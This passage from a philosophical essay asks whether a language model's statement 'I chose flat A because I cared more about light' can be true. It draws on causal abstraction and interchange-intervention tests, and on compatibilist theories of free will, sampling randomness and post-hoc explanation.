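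One difficulty is that a list of activations is much less clearly a version of a preference than crimson is a shade of red. Two models could store the same weighting in vectors that have nothing in common except their effects. Another difficulty is that proportionality may be a requirement on good explanations rather than on causes. Geiger and colleagues write that citing crimson would be "misleading, if not incorrect", and that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose of the explanation. If citing crimson is only misleading, Kim could accept everything Yablo says about the pigeon and still hold that preferences explain outputs without causing them.

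### Interventions and difference-makers

In James Woodward's account of causation, one variable causes another, roughly, if an intervention on the first would change the second. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts this approach, on which explaining an event means finding what made a difference to it and being able to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Woodward, like Yablo, rejects the premise about double causes. An intervention on the preference would change the output, and so would a suitable intervention on the activations, so both count as causes and neither excludes the other.

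An intervention is supposed to change one variable and leave the rest alone, but nobody can change a model's preference without changing some of its activations. If the activations have to stay fixed, no intervention on a preference is possible, and preferences cause nothing. Woodward answers that only variables that can vary independently of the one being changed have to stay fixed. For example, nobody can change whether a card is red without changing its shade, but researchers can still test whether pigeons respond to red.

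A follower of Kim could reply that such a test directly changes only the shade, or in a network the activations, and that the preference changes automatically with them. To answer this, we would need evidence that the details of the activations don't affect the choice as long as the preference stays the same.

Christian List and Peter Menzies made that requirement explicit in 2009. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies their test to AI systems. A state is a difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

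- If the agent did not have the state, it would not perform the action.
- If the agent had the state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" counts as a cause because he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and with it he would still have raised his arm in a slightly different meeting. The exact state of his neurons doesn't count as a cause, because his arm would still have gone up if one neuron had fired a little later. A network's exact activations at layer 40 don't count either, because slightly different activations would have led to the same behaviour.

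Which premise is the problem depends on what "cause" means. If it means a sufficient cause, the premise about double causes is false, because crimson and red are both sufficient for the peck, and that isn't strange. If it means a difference-making cause, the premise about physical causes is in doubt, because the exact activations were sufficient for "A" but didn't make the difference. Kim's argument works only if "cause" means the same thing throughout, and List and Menzies deny that any one meaning makes all the premises true.

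List puts the same point in terms of control variables, a notion he takes from John Campbell and Adina Roskies. A control variable is one whose changes lead to systematic changes in the outcome. List thinks an AI system has causal control over its actions if the best control variables are sometimes its goals and representations, and not always details of the underlying algorithm.

The comparison between a preference and one exact set of activations is a little unfair, because we can also describe activations coarsely. Suppose the model outputs "A" whenever its activations at layer 40 lie on one side of some boundary, and "B" otherwise. The description "the activations lie on this side" refers only to activations, and it passes both parts of the test. If it is also true in exactly the runs where the model gives enough weight to light, it would be natural to say that having the preference is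 the same thing as having activations on that side. This would bring List's position close to Kim's own solution, at least for a single model.

It doesn't matter to a user which of these philosophers is right, as long as some such state exists and the choice depends on it. "I cared more about light" could be true whether the preference is identical to a region of activations or merely depends on one. If there is no such region, the sentence is not a true explanation of this choice, whichever reply to Kim is correct.

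### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* gives a way to check for such a state. Geiger and colleagues start with a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and letting everything else run. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The hypothesis about the flats is a much smaller causal model, with variables for the two weights, the four scores, the two totals and the choice.

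Call the network L and the small model H. Let τ be a map that translates states of the network into values of the small model's variables, and let ω be a map that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the small model. The two sides have to agree. (Geiger and colleagues call this an exact transformation. They reserve "constructive abstraction" for the case in which each variable of the small model has its own separate group of variables in the network.)

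A map of this kind can discard detail by ignoring some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, or merging several values into one. Geiger and colleagues connect the merging of values to Yablo's pigeon, because a map that sends both crimson and scarlet to "red" merges two values. If the pigeon pecked at one but not the other, the equation would fail. Similarly, all the activations that τ translates as "40 for light, 80 for quiet" must have the same effect on the small model's variables. A follower of Kim could reasonably ask for evidence that they do.

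Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious method is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair and then compare the two results. In a small network they built by hand, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) for the first pair. Both are zero if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. One neuron alone isn't enough to tell whether the objects match, but a map that checks whether the two neurons have equal values recovers the answer.

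Networks that learn from examples are harder to interpret. When Geiger and several co-authors trained a network on this task, they couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the steps of the obvious method. But they found a match after rotating the space of activations, which amounts to describing the activations along different axes.

In the flats example, suppose one neuron holds the sum of the two weights and another holds the weight on light minus the weight on quiet. With weights of 80 on light and 40 on quiet, the neurons hold 120 and 40. Half the sum of these values is the weight on light, and half their difference is the weight on quiet. To change only the weight on light, from 80 to 40, researchers would convert the neurons' values into weights, make the change and convert back, which would set the neurons to 80 and 0. The model should then score A at 44 and B at 48, and switch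 to B.

### Changing the preference and watching the choice

Most tests of causal abstraction use interchange interventions. Researchers copy part of the network's state from one run (the source run) into another (the base run). They then make the matching swap in the small model and check whether it gives the same output as the network.

For the base run, take the original prompt about flats A and B, in which the model's weights are 80 for light and 40 for quiet. For the source run, take a prompt about a tenant who sleeps badly, and suppose that the weights are then 40 for light and 80 for quiet. Researchers patch the state that supposedly holds the weights from the source run into the base run. The small model now gives:

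- Flat A: 40 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.2 = 36 + 16 = 52
- Flat B: 40 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.8 = 16 + 64 = 80

If the state is the preference that "I cared more about light" refers to, and it caused the choice, the network has to switch from "A" to "B".

A single switch isn't very convincing, because the patch might have damaged the network or carried over the answer instead of the preference. Testing more pairs of flats can rule out both possibilities. Each score below lists light first, then quiet.

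| Flats in the base run | Choice before the patch | Totals for A and B after the patch | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.4, 0.8) | A | 52 and 80 | B |
| A (0.9, 0.8), B (0.4, 0.2) | A | 100 and 32 | A |
| A (0.3, 0.9), B (0.8, 0.2) | B | 84 and 48 | A |

In the second row, flat A is better in both respects, so a patch that makes the model choose B has done something other than change its preference. The third row can be used to detect a patch that simply pushes the model towards "B". Researchers can also choose the flats in the source run so that the badly sleeping tenant's answer is "A". Patching that run's state into the first row will then leave the output at "A" if the patch carries the answer, but change it to "B" if the patch carries the preference.

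The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the small model give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the small model exactly abstracts the network if the score is 100%, and approximately abstracts it if the score is lower. In practice, researchers test only a sample of the possible swaps, so even a perfect score is evidence of exact abstraction but doesn't prove it.

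The score also depends on which swaps they choose. If 70 out of 100 are like the second row, a patch with no effect will score 70%. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source inputs are always identical, the score is just the ordinary accuracy of the small model's predictions.

If the output stays at "A" when it should change, researchers may have patched the wrong part of the network, patched it after other parts had already used the weights, or missed a second copy of the weights. They would have to try other layers and patch several places at once. But they can't replace all the activations in a layer, because the rest of the run would then be identical to the source run and give the same answer.

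If a thorough search finds no part of the network that produces the predicted changes, the model probably does not choose by computing the weighted sum. The weights of 80 and 40 might still summarise its choices well enough to be a real pattern in Dennett's sense. "I cared more about light" would then describe a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a state that produced this choice.

If the output changes as predicted, the first part of List's test is met, because without the preference the model would not have chosen A. To test the second part, researchers would patch in the other direction, putting the 80-and-40 state into runs about people who sleep badly and checking whether the model picks the bright flat. They would vary the wording and the order of the flats across these runs. If the patches worked in both directions, the preference would count as a cause of the choice, but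 this wouldn't show that the model's explanation came from the preference.

Researchers can test beliefs in the same way. Suppose they patch the model's representation of the flats so that A has 0.4 for light and B has 0.9, although the prompt still gives the original scores. With weights of 80 and 40, A gets 40 and B gets 104, so the model should pick B. It would be natural to say that the model now mistakes B for the brighter flat. The state therefore also meets Geiger, Harding and Icard's additional condition that a representation must be able to be wrong.

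If a network departs from the weighted sum in 5% of cases, we could say that it weighs light against quiet and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it flawlessly follows a more complicated rule that includes those cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler account may be better if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. A perfect fit can't be the only thing that counts in favour of an account, because then no network would ever misrepresent anything.

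### Maps that can fit anything

In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because someone can always label its states as the program's steps. Many philosophers thought a causal requirement would prevent this. Causal abstraction has such a requirement, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it isn't enough if there is no limit on the maps used to label the states.

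Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

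Given these, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under the kinds of swaps researchers actually use. If the activations still identify the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and assign them whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. After a swap, the map can select activations that lead to the output predicted from the algorithm. The match then comes from the map and not from how the network works.

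Such a map might exist even if no one can find it. Researchers often search for maps with a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's predictions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with extending this method to large language models. The standard version allows only rotations and similar linear maps. Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as the maps instead, and tried them on models that should have failed.

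One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learned the task. Yet the complex maps achieved a perfect score on untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random. On the task with two pairs of objects, an untrained network scored over 80%.

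So a high score for "the model weighs light against quiet" is weak evidence if the map was powerful enough, because the same description might have scored as well on a network that had never learned anything about flats.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily use information that is laid out linearly, so a linear map is less likely to compute something that the network doesn't. In the experiments with names, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only after full training. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. But they also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, with the size of a vector marking the position of a symbol. A linear map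 would miss a preference stored like that, so a failed search with linear maps doesn't prove that there is no preference.

Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the solution. They know of no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its score, so they recommend deciding case by case.

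Testing the map on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, the score dropped sharply. A map for the flats should therefore have to work for cities, wordings and pairs of scores that weren't used to find it. Researchers could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores 95%, a score of 97% on the real model is only weak evidence for the map.

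### More than one account that fits

These precautions don't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

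The network was small enough for the researchers to check every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, each in more than one place. They also looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found many of them, with more than one consistent interpretation of a given part. These results didn't depend on elaborate maps that recoded the activations, so banning such maps would not have prevented them.

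Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there should be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues think researchers should judge a description of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for the purpose at hand. This is a good reply to the claim that explaining a choice by the network's circuits rules out explaining it by a preference. But it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. Méloux and colleagues do allow that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

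Whether this matters for the flats depends on how the competing accounts differ. A model could compute a total for each flat and compare the totals, 80 and 64. It could also start from the differences between the flats. Flat A is ahead by 0.5 in light and behind by 0.6 in quiet, and 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.6 = 16, so A scores higher. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, and perhaps no experiment on a given network could tell them apart. But the user didn't ask about the order of the calculation, and both algorithms give light twice the weight of quiet, so "I cared more about light" is true on either account.

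Other accounts would make the sentence false. Friedman and Duede worry that researchers find the concepts they start with, and note that describing the squares in Othello as "black" and "white" gives very different results from describing them as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a state that researchers have labelled "weight on light" might be a weight on price, if bright flats in the prompts also tend to be expensive. Patching that state would change the model's choices exactly as predicted in every test where the brighter flat is also the more expensive one. To find out which weight it is, researchers would have to include flats that are bright and cheap.

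## Choosing between alternatives in a deterministic program

Even if a preference for light caused the answer "A", someone could deny that the model chose it. At temperature 0, the prompt and the parameters in principle fix the answer, so "B" was never going to appear. Choosing seems to require at least two options that the chooser could have taken.

The same problem arises for people. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, the person who rented a flat for its light was always going to rent that flat. Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% called themselves compatibilists.

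The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two ways in which determinism seems to threaten free choice. It seems to leave people unable to do anything other than what they do, and it seems to prevent them from being the ultimate source of their actions, since the causes go back to before they were born. Both threats look worse for a language model, because anyone with a copy can run the same prompt again and get the same answer, and because a company deliberately trained the model to have many of its preferences.

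### What compatibilists ask for

Thomas Hobbes thought that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want. Later compatibilists took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. Determinism doesn't make this false, because it only rules out a different future given the same past, and if she had wanted something else, the past would have been different.

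A language model can meet this requirement. In the patching experiment from the previous section, researchers replace a preference for light with a preference for quiet. If the model then switches to "B", it would have chosen differently if it had wanted to.

The Encyclopedia considers this account of alternatives refuted and gives the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have taken the blond puppy if she had wanted it, but she couldn't want it, so taking it was not really open to her. Training could similarly leave a model unable to favour quiet over light, whatever the prompt. Patching in that preference would still make the model output "B", even though no conversation could give it the preference.

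Harry Frankfurt proposed a different requirement in 1971, that people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. An addict who hates his craving does what he wants when he takes the drug, but he wishes the craving hadn't moved him. To meet Frankfurt's requirement, a model would need attitudes towards its own preferences that affect which preference it acts on. For example, a model might be inclined to recommend whichever flat the user already likes, and also have a goal of not basing its recommendation on that inclination. If researchers strengthened the state that carries this goal and the model stopped favouring the flat the user likes, it would have something like the structure Frankfurt describes. The sentence "I stand by my preference for light" wouldn't be enough evidence, because a model could output it without any such state.

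Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. We can adapt his argument to chatbots. Suppose a filter would replace "B" with "A" if the model output "B". The model outputs "A" because flat A has more light, so the filter never does anything. The user could not have received "B", but it would be odd to say that the idle filter stopped the model from choosing.

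John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons for acting differently in an understandable pattern, and act on at least some of them. This is the easiest requirement to test on a model. The model should give more weight to quiet if the prompt adds that the tenant works nights and sleeps during the day, but not if it adds that the tenant is called Karl. Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own, which partly means that agents have come to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame for the actions it produces. It is much less clear how to test a model for that.

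The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* notes that Frankfurt's and Fischer's views both have trouble with manipulation cases, in which someone else engineers an agent to meet all the requirements for acting freely. A brainwashed man may endorse his new desires and respond to reasons based on them, but many people would hesitate to call his actions free. Post-training is a real process of roughly this kind, since it can give a model both a preference and the tendency to endorse it. A compatibilist can answer that parents also shape their children's desires on purpose. The comparison has some force, although parents can't adjust a child's desires one by one until the child gives the answers they want.

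### Possibility at two levels

List also counts as a compatibilist, but thinks free will requires alternatives in a stronger sense than "she would have if she had wanted to". On List's account, anything with free will meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: at least sometimes, there is more than one thing it could do.
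- Causal control: its beliefs and desires are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List argues that anyone who explains behaviour by goals already assumes that the agent had alternatives. For example, a political scientist explaining why someone voted for a party supposes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and chose one. The question is usually why the voter chose this party rather than another, which makes little sense if there was only one party to vote for.

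In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) argues that more than one action can be possible given an agent's state, even if determinism is true. Determinism means that only one sequence of events can follow from the exact physical state of the world. But a description of an agent's beliefs, desires and surroundings leaves out most of the physical detail. Many exact states fit the same description, and they may lead to different actions.

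We can show this with a toy version of the model that chooses flats. Suppose it can be in only four exact states after reading the prompt. In each, the weight on quiet is 40, and the totals come from the flats' scores as before.

| Exact state | Weight on light | Total for A | Total for B | Next output | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 64 | A | Cares more about light |
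| 2 | 60 | 62 | 56 | A | Cares more about light |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 52 | A | Cares more about light |
| 4 | 44 | 47.6 | 49.6 | B | Cares more about light |

Each exact state has only one successor. But if we know only that the model gives more weight to light, its output could still be either "A" or "B".

List makes this precise with histories, which are sequences of states over time. Write h_t for the part of a history h up to time t. A system is deterministic if, for any two possible histories h and h′ and any time t,

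if h_t = h′_t, then h = h′

In a deterministic system, histories that have been the same so far stay the same. The toy model is deterministic because its four exact histories start in four different states, so no two share a beginning and then diverge. Replacing each exact state with its coarse description leaves only two histories, "cares more about light, then A" and "cares more about light, then B". These have the same beginning and different endings, so the system isn't deterministic at this level. List calls an action agentially possible if it occurs in some coarse history that matches the actual one up to now. By that definition, both "A" and "B" were possible.

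"Gives light more than 1.2 times the weight of quiet" also describes the model's preferences, and it is true of the first three states in the table and false of the fourth. This is a difficulty because, at that level of detail, the preferences determine the answer and leave no alternative open. List would reply that how much detail to include depends on our best theory of agency. For people, the best theories make some actions more likely than others without fixing which one a person takes. List told Horgan, in *Free Will Is Real*, that strict determinism in psychology, unlike determinism in physics, would be evidence against free will.

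Some language models may come close to having a deterministic psychology, at least on simple tasks. List considers a chess computer that rates every legal move and plays the best one. It could count as a simple agent with many options, but a rule that assigns a next move to each position explains its play equally well, so List doesn't credit it with free will. The same reasoning would apply to a model that always followed the weighted sum. List could reply that preferring one option doesn't make the others unavailable, since people sometimes act against their preferences, but this reply needs evidence that the model sometimes does so too. List's argument is therefore stronger for systems too complicated to explain without mentioning goals, and it gets weaker for a given task as researchers find simpler rules that predict what the model will do.

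### Whether the alternatives are only gaps in a description

One objection is that the coarse description is incomplete. In reply to List's blog post defending the view, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, a reader called Jesús Zamora wrote that even a very detailed weather report doesn't settle whether it will rain tomorrow. The report leaves something out, since two exact copies of the atmosphere would have the same weather tomorrow, so its failure to settle the question doesn't give the atmosphere the power to produce either outcome.

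Researchers can make exact copies of a language model's state, run both and get "A" each time. List accepts facts like these but thinks they concern only the lower level. A system is indeterministic at the higher level if its higher-level state doesn't determine what happens next, and a lower-level state that does determine it isn't evidence against this. List also rejects the idea that only the most detailed description is about reality, because there may be no most detailed level.

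List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of the word "can", which helps explain the disagreement. Kratzer argued in 1977 that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, though speakers often leave that part out. Someone can get from London to Paris by train in view of the timetable, but not in view of their bank balance. In Kratzer's example, a judge wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a professor replies that he could not have, given the whole situation, which is not what the judge was asking about.

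The model could not have output "B" given its exact activations, but it could have given its ability to read both descriptions, compare them and output either letter. List and Zamora could accept both statements, which are true, but they disagree about which matters for free choice. *Compatibilist libertarianism* objects that List's account does not address the traditional problem, in which determinism is still a worry. That objection seems fair if the question is whether the future was open with every detail of the past held fixed. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further and uses assumptions to which List's approach is committed to build a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of the agent.

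Users of a chatbot mostly need the more ordinary sense of "can". If they ask why the model didn't recommend flat B, it helps to know whether the model considered B and preferred A, or never took in the description of B.

### "I can do no other"

Dennett and List both defend free will, but they disagree about whether it requires alternatives. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who was asked in 1521 to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Hardly anyone thinks Luther was denying responsibility. Dennett concluded that a choice can be free even if the person could not have chosen differently, as long as the choice is their own.

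List thinks that Luther could have recanted, though only by betraying his convictions. In *Two intuitions about free will*, Rabinowicz and List (2014) develop this view by distinguishing what an agent can do from what an agent can do with endorsement. Luther had at least two options but could endorse only one. They conclude that free will requires the ability to act otherwise, but not in general the ability to do so with endorsement.

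Chatbots often produce sentences like Luther's. Suppose a model outputs "I can't recommend flat B, because the building failed its fire inspection." Dennett would mainly ask whether the refusal comes from the model's own goals. List would also require that the model could recommend B, which it evidently could if it does so once the prompt says that the building has passed. If the developer's software had instead blocked the letter "B", "I can't" would be literally true, but the fire inspection would have nothing to do with it.

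### What a random draw adds

At temperatures above 0, the model seems to have alternatives even without a philosophical argument. For example, if the sampler picks "A" with probability 0.7 at T = 1, the user gets "B" in the other 30% of runs.

But it is hard to see how the sampler could give the model a choice. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but not the activations. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) also describes nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, "A" passes on its own, so the software never draws "B". If these settings determined whether the model had a choice, a developer could give it one or take it away without changing the network.

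The draw usually isn't physically random either. Software normally produces "random" numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who records the seed can replay the run. Suppose the formula produces a number r between 0 and 1, and the software outputs "A" if r is below 0.7 and "B" otherwise. In four runs with the same prompt, r is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. These are again four exact states with one successor each, three leading to "A" and one to "B". This time even a complete description of the model's preferences leaves both answers open, because the runs differ only in r.

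So by List's definition both answers are possible, but nothing about the agent determines which one it gives. Rabinowicz and List call this kind of selection "picking" and don't think it is enough for free action, because the agent also has to endorse the action. If the model's preferences support only flat A, "B" is possible but not endorsed, and the runs that produce it resemble slips of the tongue. Rabinowicz (2024) still thinks their proposal was on the right track but needs elaboration.

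The claim that the model chose is stronger at a temperature of 0. List's test for causal control requires that the model would also pick A in similar circumstances if it had the same preference. At a temperature of 1, it doesn't pick A in 30% of runs, even when the circumstances are identical. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, which the model wasn't using to compare the flats.

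### When a different wording changes the answer

At a temperature of 0, a model may still give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. Suppose it outputs "A" when the user asks "Which flat should I take?" and "B" when the user asks "Which of these flats would be better for me?" On List's account, this could be evidence that both answers were open to the model. If a good psychological theory would treat the two prompts as the same situation, then the same agential state led to different actions.

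The change of answer could have at least three explanations, which researchers can tell apart by measuring the weights under both wordings.

1. The new wording changed the preference. Perhaps "for me" made the model give more weight to the user's sleep. The model was then in two different agential states, so the change is not evidence that either of them left both answers open. It could even be a response to a reason, though not a very good one.
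2. The preference stayed the same and the options were nearly tied, as in the third row of the table, where the totals are 53 and 52. A trivial difference can tip a person between two equally good flats too, and we still say that the person chose.
3. The preference stayed the same, flat A was well ahead, and the model output "B" anyway. Here the wording overrode the preference.

The third case is mere instability. It might technically satisfy List's condition about alternatives, but it counts against the condition about control, because the same preference no longer leads to the same choice in similar circumstances. Fischer and Ravizza would also object, because a mechanism that responds to reasons should change its answer when someone supplies a reason and keep it when nothing relevant has changed.

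Researchers can therefore learn very little from a single reworded prompt. They would need to make many changes that bear on the choice, such as adding a night shift or a new bus route under the window, and many that don't, such as replacing "flat" with a synonym or reordering the options. If the model changed its answer for the first kind but not the second, it would be natural to say that it could have chosen B and had a reason not to. If the synonym changed the answer as often as the night shift did, "I chose A" would overstate what the model did.

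### What "because" explains

Suppose a model running at temperature 1 gives "A" a probability of 0.7, produces "A", and then says "I chose A because I cared more about light." The stated reason could explain why "A" had a probability of 0.7 or why this run produced "A".

R can explain the probability quite well. Suppose that "A" would have had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.7 if the model had the opposite preference. The preference for light then accounts for the difference. But it was just as strong in every run that produced "B", so it doesn't by itself explain why the model output "A" this time.

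To find out whether the preference made the difference in a particular run, we can keep r fixed and change the preference:

- If r is below 0.3, the model outputs "A" with either preference.
- If r is between 0.3 and 0.7, it outputs "A" if it prefers light and "B" if it prefers quiet.
- If r is 0.7 or above, it outputs "B" with either preference.

Out of every 100 runs with a preference for light, about 70 produce "A". In 40 of these the preference made the difference, and in the other 30 the model would have output "A" anyway. So in this example, "I chose A because I cared more about light" is true in only about 57% of the runs that produce "A", if "because" means that the answer would otherwise have been different. The network never receives r, so it cannot determine afterwards which kind of run it was in.

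People also commonly use "because" in a looser sense. Rabinowicz and List point out that a cause can make its effect more likely without guaranteeing it. Smoking can cause a person's lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. In that sense the preference helped to cause every "A", because it made "A" more likely. This is a reasonable way to understand the model's sentence, as long as nobody concludes that the model would give the same answer next time.

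If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, much of the randomness may occur in the reasoning. For example, it might write "light matters most here" in 70% of runs and "noise is the main worry" in the rest, then almost always recommend the matching flat. The written reason might then explain the answer very well, even though a random draw determined which reason the model wrote.

### Objections to calling it choice

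Keshet would reject the word "choice" even for a model that passed every test so far. He argues that moral responsibility requires agents who can commit themselves, that is, take an action as their own, answer for it, and later stand by it or disown it. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, or states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that reads 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models also have only derived intentionality, because they learn statistical relations between tokens and have no point of view from which to endorse their output. A model may output that people ought to keep promises and later output a justification for breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the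 two.

Keshet writes of sampling that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", and List would agree. They disagree about what happens before the draw. Keshet holds that models fail even a compatibilist test like Fischer and Ravizza's, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their behaviour. But a system that learns correlations could still have learned to respond to reasons, and inferring otherwise from its training looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Researchers can test whether a night shift changes the answer and a synonym doesn't. Keshet's claim about intrinsic intentionality is harder to test, and Dennett denied that even people have meaning that doesn't depend on interpretation.

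The philosopher Frank Martela reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about some AI agents. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his study of Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Like the coding agents mentioned earlier, these agents make and revise plans, but they also set their own goals. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will. He doesn't claim that the agents are conscious, or that they have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of causes.

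Martela's argument depends on there being no good explanation of a system's behaviour that leaves out goals. That is plausible for an agent that spends hours gathering materials and building tools in Minecraft, but much less plausible for a model that outputs one letter, for the same reasons that apply to the thermostat and the chess computer.

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran object to List's whole approach. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that List conflates functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. They distinguish three levels:

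- Functional autonomy: the system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without a person directing it in real time.
- Strong free will: it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of values, which they think requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and regret.
- Moral responsibility: it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

They place all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy. One of their arguments draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. A system whose goal was supplied by a developer doesn't meet that condition. They also cite experiments in which people credited robots with free will only if they assumed the robots were conscious. Their practical worry is that developers will escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision.

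List says explicitly that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which answers the charge of conflating the two. Responsibility also requires moral cognition, which List thinks many animals with free will lack. So a developer can't use List's argument alone to conclude from "the system chose" that "we are not to blame". On the source of goals, List notes that judges don't ask whether defendants controlled everything that formed their characters. List also argues that beliefs and goals can be the difference-making causes of what an agent does, contrary to the critique's claim that List treats higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power.

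The critique is more persuasive about terminology. Its description of functional autonomy is close to what List means by free will, so part of the dispute is over what to call the same capacity. Many people take "free will" to imply that someone deserves praise or blame. Martela says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, although he agrees with List that free will isn't sufficient for it. A developer who wanted to avoid responsibility could easily quote the claim and leave out the qualification.

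### "I chose" without blame

One can consistently accept that a model is an agent and deny that it is responsible for what it does. We already talk about dogs this way. When a dog chooses the fuller of two bowls, we can explain the choice by what the dog saw and wanted, without thinking it deserves blame for leaving less for the cat.

On this view, "I chose A because I cared more about light" is true if the model took in both flats as options, compared them, and output "A" because of how it weighed light against quiet. The truth of the sentence does not depend on whether the model deserves credit for good advice. If flat A turns out to be too noisy to live in, the sentence can still be true, but responsibility for the bad advice lies with people, such as those who built the system or offered it to the public as a guide to renting.

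A human letting agent who says "I chose this one for you" usually takes on an obligation to defend the choice and perhaps to put things right if it turns out badly. Users may think the model takes on the same obligation when it says this. Whether a model can commit itself in this way is a separate question from whether it describes its choice correctly.

"I chose" is sometimes the wrong expression, even when it doesn't suggest blame. If the flats were almost tied and a random number determined the answer, "I had no strong preference, and A came up" would be more accurate. If the model picked A because the prompt listed it first, then "I chose it for the light" is false, and "I chose it" is misleading, because comparing the flats did not affect the answer.

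## What makes an explanation a post-hoc story

People who doubt a model's explanation of its own choice often call it a post-hoc story. "Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", so the phrase could mean only that the explanation came after the choice. People also use it to mean that different processes produced the choice and the explanation, or that the explanation is false. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

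### Late, separate or false

A girl adds 36 and 59 in her head and, a minute later, tells her teacher which steps she took. Her explanation comes after the fact, but it is true and based on her memory of taking those steps.

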